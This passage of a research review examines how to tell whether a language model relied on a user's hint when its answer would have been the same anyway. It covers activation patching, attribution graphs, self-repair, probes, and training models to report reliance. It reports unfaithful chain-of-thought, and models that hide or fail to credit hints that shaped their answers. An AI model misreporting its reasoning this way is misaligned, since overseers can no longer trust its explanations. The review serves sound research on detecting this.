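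The edit module is added to the model, so its corrections might take routes that the model itself doesn't use. The patches in step 6 address this. Patching only the filler tokens (line breaks and indents) recovered 11.4% of the divergence in Gemma, and patching only the question recovered 11.3% in DeepSeek. Patching both recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. These figures were 2.3 to 8.1 times as large as those from patching the same number of random tokens.

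In one example, the patch replaced Gemma's states with those from the prompt without the remark. Gemma became more likely to write that it would "determine" whether the author was in the wrong, and less likely to write that it would "choose". It also became more likely to describe the author as feeling "guilt" after an apology and less likely to write "suspicious". Im and colleagues chose the largest shifts for these examples, so they show the kind of change but not its usual size. In some cases the patch also changed the final answer.

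More than four fifths of the divergence remained after the patches. One likely reason is that the other tokens in the response could still attend to the remark directly. The result shows that filler tokens and the question carry a disproportionate share of the remark's influence, but most of that influence seems to pass through other paths.

Im and colleagues did not restrict the sample to responses with unchanged answers, so some of the divergence may come from cases where the remark changed the verdict and the response argued for the new one. They also compared the remark only with no remark, and any added sentence would produce some divergence. An experimenter could address both problems by keeping only the anecdotes where the model usually gives the same verdict under both prompts, leaving the answer letter out of the score, and adding a neutral remark to the prompt that had none. If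 the same patches still changed the framing, that would show that the opinion had an internal effect in cases that would be classified as unaffected by a removal test.

### A hint worked backwards

Attribution can also connect internal steps to one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a replacement model in which 30 million "features" replace the original neurons. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or rhyming words. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how strongly each one raised or lowered the others and the output. It also includes "error" nodes, which represent the difference between the replacement model and the original. The researchers then pruned weak connections, grouped related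 features, and tested the resulting explanation by suppressing those groups in the original model.

In one case, the model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5. It can't calculate that cosine, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the attribution graph, it worked backwards, dividing the 4 from the hint by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its intermediate steps to reach the new answer.

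A removal test would probably have detected this influence, since the answer follows the hint. A companion example is closer to an agreeing case. It required the square root of 0.64, which the model can find, and the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64. The model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, although it sometimes wavered first. Here the graph shows where the number came from, which an unchanged answer can't do.

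Graphs can also help with redundant causes by showing several routes to the same output at once. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its graph showed one route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When a suggestion agrees with the model's own answer, a graph could similarly show one route to B from the suggestion and another from memory.

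The tests that confirm a graph need careful interpretation, though. Lindsey and colleagues suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which does more than remove them. In a model trained to recommend chocolate for any recipe, one set of features contributed only weakly to "chocolate", and several independent routes contributed more. Setting these weak features to negative values still changed the answer to "vegetables". This shows that the features can influence the answer, but not that the original answer depended on them.

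The bigger problem for studying context is that the method takes the model's attention patterns as given. Attention carries information from a user's remark to later tokens, so Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the graph can't explain why the model used the hint in the cosine example. They also report that graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a graph shows no route from the suggestion to the answer, the replacement model may have missed it.

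### When the network seems to repair itself

Even a patch at the right place may barely change the output, because later parts of the network compensate for it. Wang and colleagues observed this in GPT-2 Small in 2022. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model completes the sentence with "Mary", which certain attention heads copy from the prompt. When the researchers disabled those heads, other heads, which they called backup heads, copied the name instead.

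*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in a model with 7 billion parameters. For 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer then contributed more, and late MLP layers suppressed the most likely token less. For middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in that token's logit.

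Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads in several models on ordinary text. They define the amount of repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

where the direct effect is what the head itself adds to the logit of the correct token. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

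The repair was usually partial and very uneven. It might offset most of the effect of removing a head on one token and almost none of the effect on another, and removing a helpful head occasionally improved the prediction. Partial repair leaves some of the effect measurable, and Rushing and Nanda think that researchers looking for the most important parts of a network will usually still find them. A researcher looking for a small effect of a suggestion is more likely to miss it.

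Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Before the network computes its output, it divides the residual stream by the stream's overall size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the division magnifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn that the figure is rough. They advise against setting a head's output to zero, because this can change the stream's size especially strongly, and suggest holding the normalisation fixed.

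Another part of self-repair comes from a few neurons that normally offset some of the head's effect. Suppose that a head adds 1.0 to a logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up at least 10% of one head's effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

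### Backup or counterweight?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead that much of what looks like repair is opposition already present in the intact model, and that removing a component only releases it.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength λ. At λ = 1, the core has its normal value. At 0, it is halfway between its values for the true and the false version of the statement, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite version. They then measured how much each of 81 later parts contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

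contribution = own + γλ

A part with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it contributes less to the verdict as the core's signal gets stronger. Of the 81 parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two intermediate strengths with a typical error of 9% of the range. A backup that switches on only after a failure should bend the line, but there was little sign of a bend. On the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach also followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

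The evidence covers one kind of question at one token, plus the GPT-2 test. The 81 parts were selected because they promote or suppress words about truth, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. A straight line also doesn't fully separate counterweights from backups. Some of the parts had almost no net effect in the intact model. If one of these is a counterweight, it supports the verdict on its own, but the core's signal cancels that support. Removing the signal reveals the support, which looks much like a backup taking over.

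There is also some evidence for real backups. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the input that the original name-copying heads receive, the backup heads began copying names too. They suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that whichever comes first also signals that the job is done.

The difference can be tested by removing the later component too. Suppose that a head adds 1.0 to the logit of B, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3:

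| Later component | Remove the head | Remove the later component | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, idle until the head is gone, then adds 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Counterweight, subtracts 0.7 while the head is active | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |

Removing the head alone gives the same result in both cases. The other two columns tell them apart.

Suppose the compensation is complete, so removing the head doesn't change the output. If a backup took over (preemption), the head did produce the support for B in the original run, and the null result hides this. If a counterweight was cancelling the head all along, the null result correctly shows that the head had no net effect on the output, though its signal still changed at least one later component. If normalisation was responsible, the null result is partly a product of how the experimenter removed the head. Ahmad and colleagues, who swapped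 in values from a matched statement, found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases they checked, so this problem may be smaller with matched patches than with deletion.

### Disabling the other route

The same reasoning applies to a suggestion and the model's memory. If patching out the suggestion's states leaves B in place, the experimenter can disable the memory route as well and patch again. One way to do so is to replace the states at the subject of the question with states from the same question about an invented name. With made-up numbers, the log-odds of B in the running example might be:

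| | Memory states intact | Memory states replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion states intact** | 4.60 (99%) | 2.00 (88%) |
| **Suggestion states replaced** | 3.18 (96%) | −1.10 (25%) |

The suggestion adds 1.42 nats when the memory is intact, and the answer stays the same. It adds 3.10 nats when the memory is disabled, and B goes from a guess to a confident answer.

On its own, this shows only that the suggestion could have produced B. Like the bodyguard's antidote, it may have played no part in the actual outcome. Patching can check this if the experimenter has identified the heads that copy the letter from the suggestion. The experimenter disables the memory again, but holds the output of those heads at its value from the original run. If the log-odds stay near 2.00, the heads were already supplying the letter when the memory was working. If the log-odds fall to about −1.10, the heads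 began copying only after the memory was disabled, so the suggestion was a fallback. This test applies Halpern and Pearl's safeguard, with the state of the heads as the variable that records whether the model fell back on the suggestion.

The hard part of this check is finding which components carry each source. For backups, Mueller recommends disabling the components already known to matter, then looking for others that have started to matter. When two sources are active at once, there may be no known component to start from. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time to the disabled set, but it can't get started if every single removal has no effect. In practice, single removals rarely have no effect at all. In models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that changing either neuron affected some later components, and changing both affected more. For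 small changes, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, because when only one neuron is changed, the other still carries part of the signal.

Each additional replacement in a joint patch also takes the network further from any state that a real prompt would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that models can behave erratically in such states. An experimenter should therefore also replace random sets of the same number of states, to see how much disruption alone changes the answer. If B remains likely after both replacements, the memory route may still be partly active through other tokens, just as a missed copy of a passage can preserve the answer in a deletion test.

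## Can a probe, or the model itself, tell reliance from agreement?

Patching examines one run at a time, and the experimenter must choose which states to overwrite. A probe is a small classifier trained on many runs to predict a label from the model's activations. To build one for hints, an experimenter records the activations at one layer and one token in thousands of hinted runs, labels each run, and trains the classifier on the results. If it also predicts the labels on new questions, the activations contain information about the label.

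The simplest probes are linear. One kind takes the average activations of the switching cases and subtracts the average of the agreeing cases:

**w** = **μ**_switching − **μ**_agreeing

The score of a new run is **w** · **x**, where **x** is its list of activations. A higher score means the run looks more like the typical switching case.

### Separating switching from agreeing cases

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes on three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B), using four sets of multiple-choice questions and three kinds of hint. The hints were an expert's opinion, a metadata tag containing an answer, and an earlier reply in which the model seemed to have already given the answer. Each question appeared once without a hint and once per option with a hint pointing to that option. One hint therefore matched the model's unaided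 answer, so the data included the cases of agreement that many hint experiments leave out. For the expert and metadata hints, the researchers dropped traces that contained words such as "hint" or "expert".

The main task was to decide, for runs that ended in the hinted answer, whether the model had switched to it or would have given it anyway. For comparison, a GPT-5 nano monitor read the prompt, the trace and the answer, and estimated whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Probes at the end of the trace clearly outperformed the monitor for Qwen and Gemma, and did so by a smaller margin for Llama. Probes that read the activations before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as the monitor with the full trace.

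In a harder task, the early probes had to distinguish switching cases from all others, including resisting ones. Their AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82, where chance is 0.5.

The comparison with the monitor favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples with the same kind of hint, while the monitor had only instructions. It would be fairer to compare the probes with a classifier trained on the text with the same labels. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) included such a classifier in a related experiment in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. They took maths problems that a model had got wrong, added a hint with the right answer, and kept the traces that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They used probes to distinguish these traces from ones in which the model had solved a problem unaided.

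| What the classifier reads | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the trace | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Text of the trace | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Activations for the question alone | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The probes beat the best alternative by about 0.1, so some of their success came from information also available in the text or the question. The two groups of traces came from different problems, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising hard problems.

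### What the labels leave out

Mirtaheri and Belkin label each run by comparing the model's final answers with and without the hint. In the main task, every run ends in the hinted answer, so the label depends only on whether the unhinted answer was the same. Suppose the model in the running example used the user's suggestion of B in half of the cases where it would have answered B anyway, and ignored it in the other half. All of these runs would get the same label, and training would push the probe to give them the same score.

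If reliance on a hint produces similar activations in switching and agreeing cases, some agreeing cases will still score high. The evaluation counts these as false alarms, but the model might have used the hint in a few of them. The scores can't distinguish those cases from ordinary errors.

A probe could also succeed without detecting any use of the hint, by finding the answer the model was already leaning toward and comparing it with the hinted one. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, show that the first step is often easy. They tested five small models on two-option questions without hints. Linear probes on the activations at the last token before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. The probes did worse on logic puzzles, where written reasoning helped the models more.

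An experimenter could measure how much of the accuracy of Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes this shortcut explains. They would use a separate probe to predict the unaided answer from the prompt without the hint, then check whether that prediction matches the hint. If this simple comparison worked as well as Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes, there would be no reason to think those probes had found anything about how the model used the hint.

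The labels are also uncertain. Mirtaheri and Belkin took one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable token. This removes the randomness of sampling, but a model that barely prefers C to B gets the same label as one that would almost never choose B. Angdembay and colleagues sampled their answers and then checked how stable the labels were. On a fresh attempt without the hint, the models solved 59% of the problems they had supposedly needed it for, and fewer than 30% stayed unsolved through two more attempts. Many of the recorded switches could therefore have happened without the hint.

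### Readable information may have no effect

In a separate test, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict which option the hint had named. Probes applied at the end of the trace were over 86% accurate for Qwen and Gemma in every setting, compared with 20 or 25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for Llama but still well above chance. The probes could often recover the hinted option even when the model had given a different answer.

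For Qwen on MMLU with the expert hint, accuracy at one middle layer was 0.99 at the start of the trace, close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and 0.95 near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model "reengages" with the hint as it approaches its answer. Another experiment gives this some support. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) cut traces from a DeepSeek R1 model at successive points and measured the probability of the answer that misleading context had favoured. This probability typically reached 50% about 72% of the way through the trace when the context simply stated an answer, and about 35% of the way through when it contained misleading evidence. But the paper had no matching traces without the context, so part of the late rise may be due to models settling on answers late anyway.

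The low accuracy in the middle doesn't show that the hint was inactive there. The hint stays in the prompt, and any later token can attend to it directly. A state can also carry information that affects the output but that a probe fails to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from image models that count objects. Patching the objects' states changed the model's answer in the middle layers, where probes recovered little about the count, but had no effect in the final layer, where probes read the count easily.

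In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) give a clear case of readable information with no measurable effect. They trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions it used did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one point. In further tests, the depth information seemed to help the network direct its attention, so it may have had a role that the removal test did not detect.

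Reading a hint from the activations therefore shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, an experimenter can change the activations along the probe's direction, which is called steering. Cox and colleagues did this with the directions that predicted the models' answers. Steering toward the opposite answer flipped many answers, more than equally large changes in random directions did. Some models then produced false claims that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

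In an agreeing case, one could steer against the direction for "the hint names B" and see whether the log-odds of B fall by more than they do under random changes. But the hinted option and the model's answer are the same in every switching and agreeing case, so a probe trained mostly on these may learn a direction for "the answer is B" instead. To separate the two, the training data should include enough resisting cases, where the hint names one option and the model chooses another.

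### Asking a decoder or asking the model

Some probes produce language instead of a score. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a system that answers questions about a model's activations. The researchers asked a model for prime numbers it had not memorized, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked afterwards whether it had used any shortcuts, the model did not reveal the hint, but the decoder revealed it after reading only the activations at the user's message.

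This test is easier than detecting reliance when the hint agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway. The model couldn't have answered without the hint here, so the hint's presence and its use went together. A decoder that detected only the hint's presence would also have passed.

Asking the model directly requires no access to its activations, and the user can read the answer. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven frontier models to end each response with a line that began "RELIED ON" and listed any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". Judged against the labels from their removal test, the models' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.66.

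Nine of the eleven models credited only 1 to 31% of the suggestions that influenced them. Claude Opus 5.5 credited 10% and GPT-6.1 Sol 17%. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of the others, so its statements gave little information about which suggestions had influenced it. GPT-5.5 did best, crediting 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others.

### Training the model's last line

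The same paper introduces CREDIT, a method for training models to write this line accurately. It has four steps:

1. Give the model a question with a suggestion or another piece of information, and save its reasoning, answer and final line.
2. Rerun the question without the information to find out whether the answer depended on it.
3. Rewrite only the final line. If the answer depended on the information, the new line names the source and adds that the model would not have given the answer without it. Otherwise, the line reads "none".
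4. Train the model on the corrected responses.

The training used user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The table shows how different versions of Qwen3-8B then handled user suggestions.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Influential suggestions credited | Other suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Told to name only information that changed the answer | 4% | 3% | 0.51 |
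| Trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 22% | 22% | 0.50 |
| Trained with CREDIT | 86% | 14% | 0.86 |

The third row is the most surprising because that model had learned to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, where its balanced accuracy was 0.74, but not in its final line. The training examples had kept the model's original last lines, many of which read "none", so Zhou and colleagues trained it again without rewarding or penalizing that line. The retrained model still credited none of 52 influential suggestions in its final line.

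CREDIT can produce the opposite mismatch. The trained model was asked which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated and shown a tag naming Fidel Castro as the verified answer. Without the tag, it had answered Leon Trotsky every time. With the tag, its reasoning correctly noted that it was relying on the tag, but its final line read "none". The reasoning often contains a draft of this line, and the final version contradicted the draft in 2% of such responses before training and 26% after. The trained model therefore doesn't simply copy the conclusion of its reasoning into the final line.

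### How well does it work when the answers match?

A rule that attributes an answer to the suggestion whenever the two match would score well overall, because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. But users can already see whether the two match. It is harder to separate, among matching answers, cases where the model switched to the suggested answer from cases where it already agreed, as Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes did. On this task, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77, and to 0.80 on a larger set of similar questions.

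A balanced accuracy of 0.77 is less useful in practice than it may seem, because the model credited the user for nearly a third of the matching answers that it would have given anyway. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, and the model credited 86% of influential suggestions, so it must have correctly written "none" for about 68% of the suggestions that matched its answer without influencing it.

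On this test set, about 40% of the matching answers depended on the suggestion, and when the model credited the suggestion, it was right about 64% of the time. A more capable model would depend on suggestions less often. If only 50 of 1,000 matching answers depended on the suggestion and the error rates stayed the same, the model would credit the suggestion for 43 of those 50 and also for 304 of the other 950. Only about one in eight of those credits would be correct. Its "none" answers would be right about 99% of the time, compared with 95% for a model that always wrote "none".

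CREDIT also transferred unevenly to kinds of information absent from the training data. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers hidden in question metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 for users who claimed expertise. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the templates, these gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08, partly because the untrained model already did better with the new wording. Accuracy rose only from 0.62 to 0.63 for answers placed in the system prompt (the instructions a company gives a model before the user's message). One neutral note in the system prompt led the trained model to give the wrong answer almost every time, but the model credited the note in only 2% of the cases where it influenced the answer.

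Training a model on one kind of source can make it worse at identifying others. A version trained only on user suggestions fell from 0.72 to 0.53 on tool outputs, because it had learned to name either the user or nothing. A line reading "none" may therefore mean only that the model has never learned to name that kind of source.

### When a "false" attribution might be true

Zhou and colleagues inspected 50 false attributions by the trained Qwen3-8B. In 48 of them, the model had credited information it did not need. In 33 of the 50, all four reruns without the information gave the same answer. For example, the model answered that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses and said it would not have given this answer without the user's suggestion, although it also answered 32 in every rerun without the suggestion.

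That last sentence is wrong as a statement about dependence. But the model might still have used the suggestion, for example by starting from 32 and looking for confirmation. If so, it correctly reported its reliance when it named the user, and only its claim about what would have happened without the suggestion was false.

Some evidence supports the charitable reading. Among answers that matched the information but did not depend on it, the model credited the information in 40% of cases when three of four reruns produced the same answer, and in 16% when all four did. A suggestion would plausibly have more influence when the model's own answer is less stable. In two of the inspected cases, including the "Quality Vandal" question described earlier, annotators saw the reasoning defer to the supplied information.

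The same pattern would appear if the model had learned to treat uncertainty as a sign of influence. In the training data, suggestions are more likely to change an answer when the model is unsure of it. A model could therefore reach a decent score by crediting the user whenever it was unsure, even when it had ignored the suggestion. Zhou and colleagues tested a simple version of this by asking the untrained model, without reasoning, whether it knew the answer. On the two larger question sets, this predicted influence less well than CREDIT, by 0.11 to 0.17. The trained model must be using more than this rough measure of confidence, but it could be using a better one. In the Monopoly case, the model credited its own knowledge of the game in its reasoning, which also counts against the charitable reading.

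Two experiments would help decide. The first compares agreeing cases in which the model credited the suggestion with agreeing cases in which it wrote "none". The two groups should be matched on how often the model gives the answer without the suggestion, estimated from many more than four reruns. The experimenter then measures the suggestion's effect in each group, using either log-odds compared with placebos or the answers the model gives when interrupted early. If the effect is larger in the credited group, the model's statements contain information about reliance. If the effects are equal, the extra credits are probably errors.

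The second experiment changes the reliance and checks whether the model's report changes too. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls this requirement grounding, meaning that a report must depend causally on the internal property it describes. An experimenter could keep the reasoning and the answer fixed, replace the internal states through which the user's suggestion influences them, and leave the suggestion in the prompt. If the model then became less likely to say the suggestion influenced it, the report would depend on those states. If the report stayed the same, the model may be judging from the text of the suggestion alone.

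A change in how often a model acknowledges a cue would not be enough to show a change in how much it relies on the cue. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered three models to acknowledge cues in their reasoning. Steering reliably raised the rate of acknowledgement in the largest, Gemma 3 12B, but the models used the cues about as often as before.

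CREDIT's training also discourages reports of reliance in agreeing cases. When the model uses a suggestion but would have given the same answer without it, the target line reads "none". A perfectly trained model would never report such reliance, so an output of "none" is no evidence that the suggestion had no effect.

### Prediction or introspection?

A model could learn to predict what a removal test would show without any access to how it reached its answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints and trained them to predict whether removing the hint would change a target model's answer, and to what. Before training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 8.9% of the time and rarely predicted a change. After training, a copy of Qwen3-8B was right about the original 83.4% of the time,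 compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained to make the same predictions about Qwen.

Qwen also predicted the results of activation patching on itself better than Llama did (64.0% versus 54.1%). Li and colleagues attribute these gaps to "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internal states to explain itself in a way that another model can't.

For hints, the advantage may have a simpler source. A copy of Qwen can reproduce the answer Qwen would give without the hint because it has nearly the same knowledge. In an agreeing case, it could answer the question again without the hint, get the same answer and correctly predict no change, all without any information about whether the hint played a part the first time. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that models can predict themselves better than others can, but argues that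 such results do not show awareness of their own processing.

A model's apparent self-knowledge can come from the prompt. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicts between context and memory. Two models had learned from examples to label how strongly each source was represented inside them, using three levels, and their labels were right 42 to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only two names from each prompt, such as "France" and "Rome" for a false claim about the French capital. It was right 50 to 57% of the time without access to the models' internal processing. The models could have used similar clues, such as how famous a country is.

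Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't predict, and the model must represent something about those states instead of merely reacting to them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could meet the first condition but not the second.

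Zhou and colleagues compared CREDIT with predictions made from the input alone, and they do not claim that it shows introspection. Among answers that matched the suggestion, a classifier given only the question and the suggested answer predicted influence with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the model's own statement raised this to 0.87. When the classifier was also given whether the suggestion was correct, it reached 0.91, and the statement added only 0.03. The statements seem to contain information that these classifiers missed, but a stronger classifier might have found it in the question.

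Other models' self-predictions provide another baseline. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour on a range of tests. The average of the other models' self-predictions matched a given model's behaviour better than its own did (0.35 versus 0.24). After removing what the models had in common, a model's self-predictions still helped a little in predicting its behaviour. They helped somewhat more on a test of agreeing with users, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

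A doctor who wants an independent second opinion needs only an accurate prediction of the removal test. Someone who wants to know whether a suggestion shaped an answer that would have been the same anyway needs a model trained on different labels. These could be how much more the suggestion shifts the log-odds than placebos do, or how much patching the suggestion's states changes the reasoning. The model could then learn to report that a suggestion made it more confident or changed its argument.

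## How can a method be checked when nobody knows whether the context was used?

A model trained on labels from log-odds or patching would also learn any mistakes in those labels. To count the mistakes, researchers need cases where they already know whether the context was used. A removal test can show whether an answer depended on a suggestion, but no test of an ordinary model can establish that a suggestion was used but not needed. When two methods give different results for a suggestion that matches the answer the model would have given anyway, researchers have no known label to show which method is right.

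More experiments of the same kind may not show whether the context was used. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a detector can't distinguish two mechanisms if they respond identically to every intervention it tries. This is nearly true by definition, but many detectors use only such responses.

Human judgement doesn't solve this problem either. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) compares eleven detection methods with labels from people who read each trace and judged whether it reflected how the model reached its answer. In an agreeing case, a sound derivation gives such a reader little evidence of whether the model used the context. Labels can also be documented incorrectly. Angdembay and colleagues found that the documentation of one human-labelled benchmark contradicted its data about what the four label codes meant. Its maintainers later corrected the documentation.

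### Cases with a known answer

The simplest way to know whether the context was used is to cut off the model's access to it, as Lorup did with the private reasoning. Any influence that a method then reports is a false alarm. With fixed-text scoring, the score can't change without that access, so this check finds leaks but can't show how often a harmless rewording is mistaken for influence. The check is more informative for methods that sample traces or rely on a judge model, because they can still go wrong by chance.

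A sham edit serves a similar purpose for activations. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changes features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates activations into a list of features and back. Because the translation is imperfect, the baseline is a sham edit that translates the activations without changing any feature. Only differences from that baseline count as effects.

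Neither check can reveal a miss. For that, the experimenter has to plant a real influence. Urbaniak and colleagues did so in a small artificial system with six random inputs, five of which determine the outcome:

*E* = 5*L*₁ + 10*L*₂ + max(5*O*₁, 5*O*₂) + 5*P* × gate

*O*₁ and *O*₂ are partly redundant because only the larger one counts, and if it drops below the other, the other counts instead. The gate is open about half the time, depending on *L*₂. When it is closed, *P* has no effect, as in preemption. The sixth input, *D*, never enters the formula, so any score it gets is noise. The researchers subtracted *D*'s score from the others and required most differences to exceed 0.151, a threshold they derived from the sampling error.

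All ten of the reported checks came out as the formula predicts. For example, *P* scored 0.112 with the gate closed, below the threshold, and 0.250 with it open, above the threshold. But the researchers had considered twelve checks, and two did not clear the threshold. One of these tested whether *P*'s score changes when the gate opens. The two scores differ by only 0.138, so the method did not clearly separate an active cause from a preempted one, even with 20,000 draws per intervention and a formula the researchers had written themselves.

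### Same answer, different reason

No known formula describes how a trained language model reaches its answers, so some researchers compile transformers from a written program whose every step they know. Such networks are much simpler than models trained on text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edit facts in a real model, so that Rihanna is a researcher in one version and a lawyer in another. Asked whether she is a singer, both versions should say no, for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" then faithfully explains the first version's answer but not the second's.

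A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher. The table shows how often five metrics did so for two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Metric | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Multi-step questions, Qwen | Multi-step questions, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Replace it with dots (filler tokens) | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
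| Insert mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Compare which input words matter for the answer and the explanation | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

On fact-checking, the filler-token metric did best for Qwen but far worse than chance for Gemma, so validating a metric on one model does not show that it works on another. On the multi-step questions, no metric reliably beat chance.

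These are graded scores, which measure how far the answer's probability moves. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, the filler-token score for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.82 to 0.008. A test that records only changed answers can't rank two explanations when neither changes the answer. That was usually the case here, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure, so the score was much lower than guessing would give.

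The constructed truth also needs checking. If the edit worked, the model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did in the fact-checking task, but it did so less than half the time in a task about analogies, so a metric's score on the analogy task means little. The main experiments made their edits by stating the new facts in the prompt, so the benchmark assumes that the model relied on a piece of context. Editing the parameters instead gave lower scores on average, though the two sets of scores correlated strongly (0.90 to 0.96).

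### Two metrics, one set of traces

When the truth is unknown, researchers can at least check whether metrics agree. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* rescored traces in two ways after a hint test had classified them as unfaithful.

The filler-token test replaces the whole trace with three dots and calls the trace faithful if the answer changes. The second test trains the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then asks for the answer with no trace. If unlearning any single step changes the answer, the trace counts as faithful. These are the totals for the professor's hint over three sets of questions:

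| Model | "Unfaithful" by the hint test | Faithful by filler tokens | Faithful by unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,497 | 565 of 1,497 (38%) | 264 of 985 (27%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 280 | 89 of 280 (32%) | 133 of 173 (77%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 643 | 53 of 118 (45%) | 49 of 58 (84%) |

The denominators differ because some traces are unsuitable for some tests. Most of the Llama 3 8B traces were empty or broken, so its percentages are based on the small share that remained.

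The metrics disagree mainly because they measure different things. The hint test checks whether the trace mentions what made the model switch its answer. The filler-token test checks whether the model needs the trace to reach its answer, and since the hint is still in the prompt, the model can often follow it without a trace. The unlearning test checks whether the knowledge in a step supports the answer. A trace can omit the hint and still contain facts that the model needed.

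The filler-token and unlearning tests could hardly have agreed on individual traces. Under the filler-token test, a trace is faithful if the answer changes without it, but the unlearning test can only use cases where the answer stays the same without it. The counts for Llama 3.2 3B are consistent with this. The filler-token test found 89 of its 280 traces faithful, which leaves 191, and the unlearning test could use 173.

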